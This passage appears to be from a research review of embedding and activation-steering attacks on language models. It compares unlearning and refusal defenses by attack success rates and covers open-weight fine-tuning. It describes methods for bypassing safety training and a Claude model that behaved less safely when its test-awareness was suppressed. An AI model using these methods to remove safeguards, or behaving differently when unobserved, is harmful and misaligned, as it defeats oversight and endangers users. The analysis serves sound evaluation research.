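The targets in those experiments were random tokens, so the models can't have learned them beforehand. The optimizer encoded them in the perturbation. Eliciting an answer with a latent-space attack therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had already learned it.

Suppose a developer has made a model forget a fact and tests it with a four-option question. An attacker who knows that the correct answer is B can optimize an embedding until the model outputs "B", but this doesn't show that the fact is still stored in the model. One of four options takes only 2 bits to specify, and the same optimizer could have made the model output "C" just as easily, so the success comes from the attacker's knowledge of the answer.

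Che and colleagues guard against this by requiring a single perturbation to work on any question. They optimized it on 64 questions, and a perturbation that had only stored those answers would not help with new ones. This works because an attacker's control over each prompt shrinks as the number of prompts grows, as the division by n in Fort's rule shows.

Another safeguard is to optimize toward a target that doesn't contain the answer. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They optimized embeddings to make the model begin its reply as if it were about to answer, then let it continue. On 55 short-answer questions they wrote for this test, the attack recovered considerably more information than simply asking did. Since the target held no facts about the books, that information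 must have come from the model.

Some of that success may be luck. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if any one of many replies contained the right keyword, which can happen by chance. They also found that sampling many replies to the plain question, with the randomness tuned, worked surprisingly well. An ordinary user of some services could do this, since it needs no access to the model's vectors. Running the same attack on a model not trained on the books would be a useful control.

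Whether the attack forced the answer matters less when the test is about refusals, because a harmful answer does harm even if the model was not inclined to give it. But if the attack's target text includes the dangerous details, the attacker already had them.

### Putting the test back on a scale

Easley and Farquhar, whose training method turns a network's early layers into the attacker, had the same problem when comparing defenses. Embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every method until they weakened the attacker.

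Successful attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings. This left hardly any room to shrink the ball around the original embeddings so that it would still allow some attacks but stop others.

Instead, they limited how many numbers the attacker could change. Each token's embedding in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. The weakest attacker could change 112 of them, or 1/32, in the same positions for every token, and the strongest could change them all. They also set every gradient entry below 0.000002 to zero, which prevents very fine adjustments. Both limits reduce the number of bits the attacker can use. Fort's experiments support the idea, since halving the share of numbers the attacker could change weakened those attacks about as much as halving the number of vectors. Even so, 112 numbers of 16 bits each come to about 1,800 bits per token, roughly a hundred times what choosing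 a token provides.

The table compares the strongest of these attacks with a realizable one. The realizable attack also uses gradients but replaces each vector with the nearest real token's vector, so it produces a prompt that someone could type. It had up to ten tries per request. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack | Token attack |
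|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 93.9 | 44.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7 | 22.2 |
| LIRA | 75.0 | 19.0 |
| AdLIRA | 49.2 | 1.5 |

Gradient difference trains the model to make harmful answers less likely and harmless ones more likely. LIRA trains the model to represent a harmful request as it would a harmless one, and AdLIRA adds the attacking layers. AdLIRA stopped about half of the embedding attacks. It stopped more attacks from an attacker with full control than the older defenses stopped from an attacker with 1/32 of that control.

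In this table, the embedding attack has a higher success rate than the token attack in every row, and it ranks the five models in the same order. But the two attacks disagree about the size of the differences between models. Gradient difference and circuit breakers look the same under the embedding attack, but the token attack succeeded twice as often against gradient difference. Between circuit breakers and LIRA, the gap is 19 points under the embedding attack and 3 under the token attack. A developer could use the embedding results to guess which model is safer, but not how much safer.

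There is also reason to doubt that the agreement would extend to other attacks. Both attacks follow gradients toward a chosen harmful answer, so it isn't surprising that they agree. Continuous adversarial training stopped GCG's suffixes but not PAIR's rewrites, which shows how badly a result of this kind can carry over to rephrased requests. Easley and Farquhar report no comparable results for rewrites.

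If a defense makes the model's gradients smaller, the limit on small gradients also deletes more of the attacker's moves, so the defense will score better even if harmful answers are as close as before. Repeating the test with several thresholds, or with an attack that doesn't use gradients, would show whether this happened.

The pattern in the embedding results held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded 93.8% of the time against the released version, 65.6% against circuit breakers and 28.1% against AdLIRA.

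### Whether a prompt can produce the same state

All of this evidence compares success rates. Another question is whether a prompt could put the model into the same internal state as a perturbation does.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) expresses the effect of changing a prompt as a change in activations. This change is the difference between the activations under the new prompt and those under the old one, at each token of the model's reply. Adding the difference to the activations under the old prompt reproduces the effect of the new prompt exactly. A perturbation set that included all such differences would therefore cover every prompt attack.

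Including all of these differences would be difficult, though, because they vary from one token of the reply to the next and depend on both prompts and everything the model has written so far. A small ball around the activations of the original request may leave most of them out.

Going from perturbations to prompts is much harder. Mishra and colleagues studied steering, which adds the same vector to a model's activations at every token, for instance to stop the model from refusing. They prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. Someone could choose the vector so that the activations at one token match those of a real prompt, but the activations at the next token would almost surely not match.

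The theorems cover only exact matches, so their experiments are more informative. They steered activations away from refusal in three models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, then searched at each position for the token that would bring the model closest to the steered state. In most cases, these tokens spelled out the original request, which the model refused as usual. So the steered states were close to the original prompt's states, but differed from them in a direction that no similar prompt produced.

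They also tried long prompts filled with examples of harmful answers. Prompts with 32 to 64 examples often got the model to comply, but they left its activations farther from the steered state than the plain request did. This suggests that a ball just large enough to include the steered states might leave out this real attack, which produces similar behavior through a different state. These tests used ten requests for each kind of steering, and nobody has searched all prompts.

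Developers need to know whether the success of steering attacks predicts the success of text attacks. Mishra and colleagues compared the two on 572 harmful requests, using a simple text attack that fixes the first word of the reply. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |

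Steering makes the two models look almost equally unsafe, though the text attack worked on only one of them. The paper concludes that evaluators should report vulnerability to prompts and to tampering separately. However, the hardened model's score of 0% applies to only one crude attack. In the *MixAT* retest, more varied prompts got past a model trained in this way, so the steering result exaggerated the hardened model's vulnerability to prompts but had some basis.

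Evaluators sometimes want to study a state that occurs in ordinary use but not in a test. Mishra and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic in which a Claude model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When testers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested, unsafe behavior increased, reaching 8% in one trial. The steering may approximate real use, which testers have trouble recreating with prompts, but they can't easily verify from inside a test how accurate the approximation is.

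### When the attacker runs the model

These doubts apply to attackers who can only send text. An attacker who has the weights and can set the embeddings directly can use any vector the software accepts. A developer who releases the weights therefore can't dismiss a failed embedding test as a false alarm.

Schwinn and colleagues show that safety training gives little protection when an attacker can add freely chosen vectors of any size after a harmful request. When they optimized the vectors for each request separately, the attack worked at some point on every request for Llama 2, Mistral and LlamaGuard, and on at least 99.4% for Vicuna. A single set of vectors optimized on half of the requests also worked on nearly all of the others. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count too, but the replies were more fluent than the models' normal ones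 and, for most models, considerably more toxic.

Outsiders can also supply vectors to a model without downloading it. Fort points to systems that insert retrieved documents as vectors instead of text, and to models that convert images into vectors and place them among the word vectors. Whoever controls the retrieval system can choose the vectors directly. Someone who can only upload a picture is limited to vectors that the image encoder can produce. This reachable set is larger than the set reachable with text prompts but smaller than the set of all vectors.

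Open weights make embedding attacks realistic, but also other attacks such as fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues found that embedding attacks took less compute than fine-tuning and were at least as successful at removing safety training. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning took less compute, with no more than 16 training steps in most cases, while the embedding and activation attacks took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model. Which method takes less compute evidently depends on the setup, and an attacker can use either.

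A defense that stops only perturbed embeddings would therefore do little to protect a released model. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points of the lost WMDP-Bio score for every unlearning method that left the model useful. Easley and Farquhar also acknowledge that their method, which resists embedding attacks, does not stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterward.
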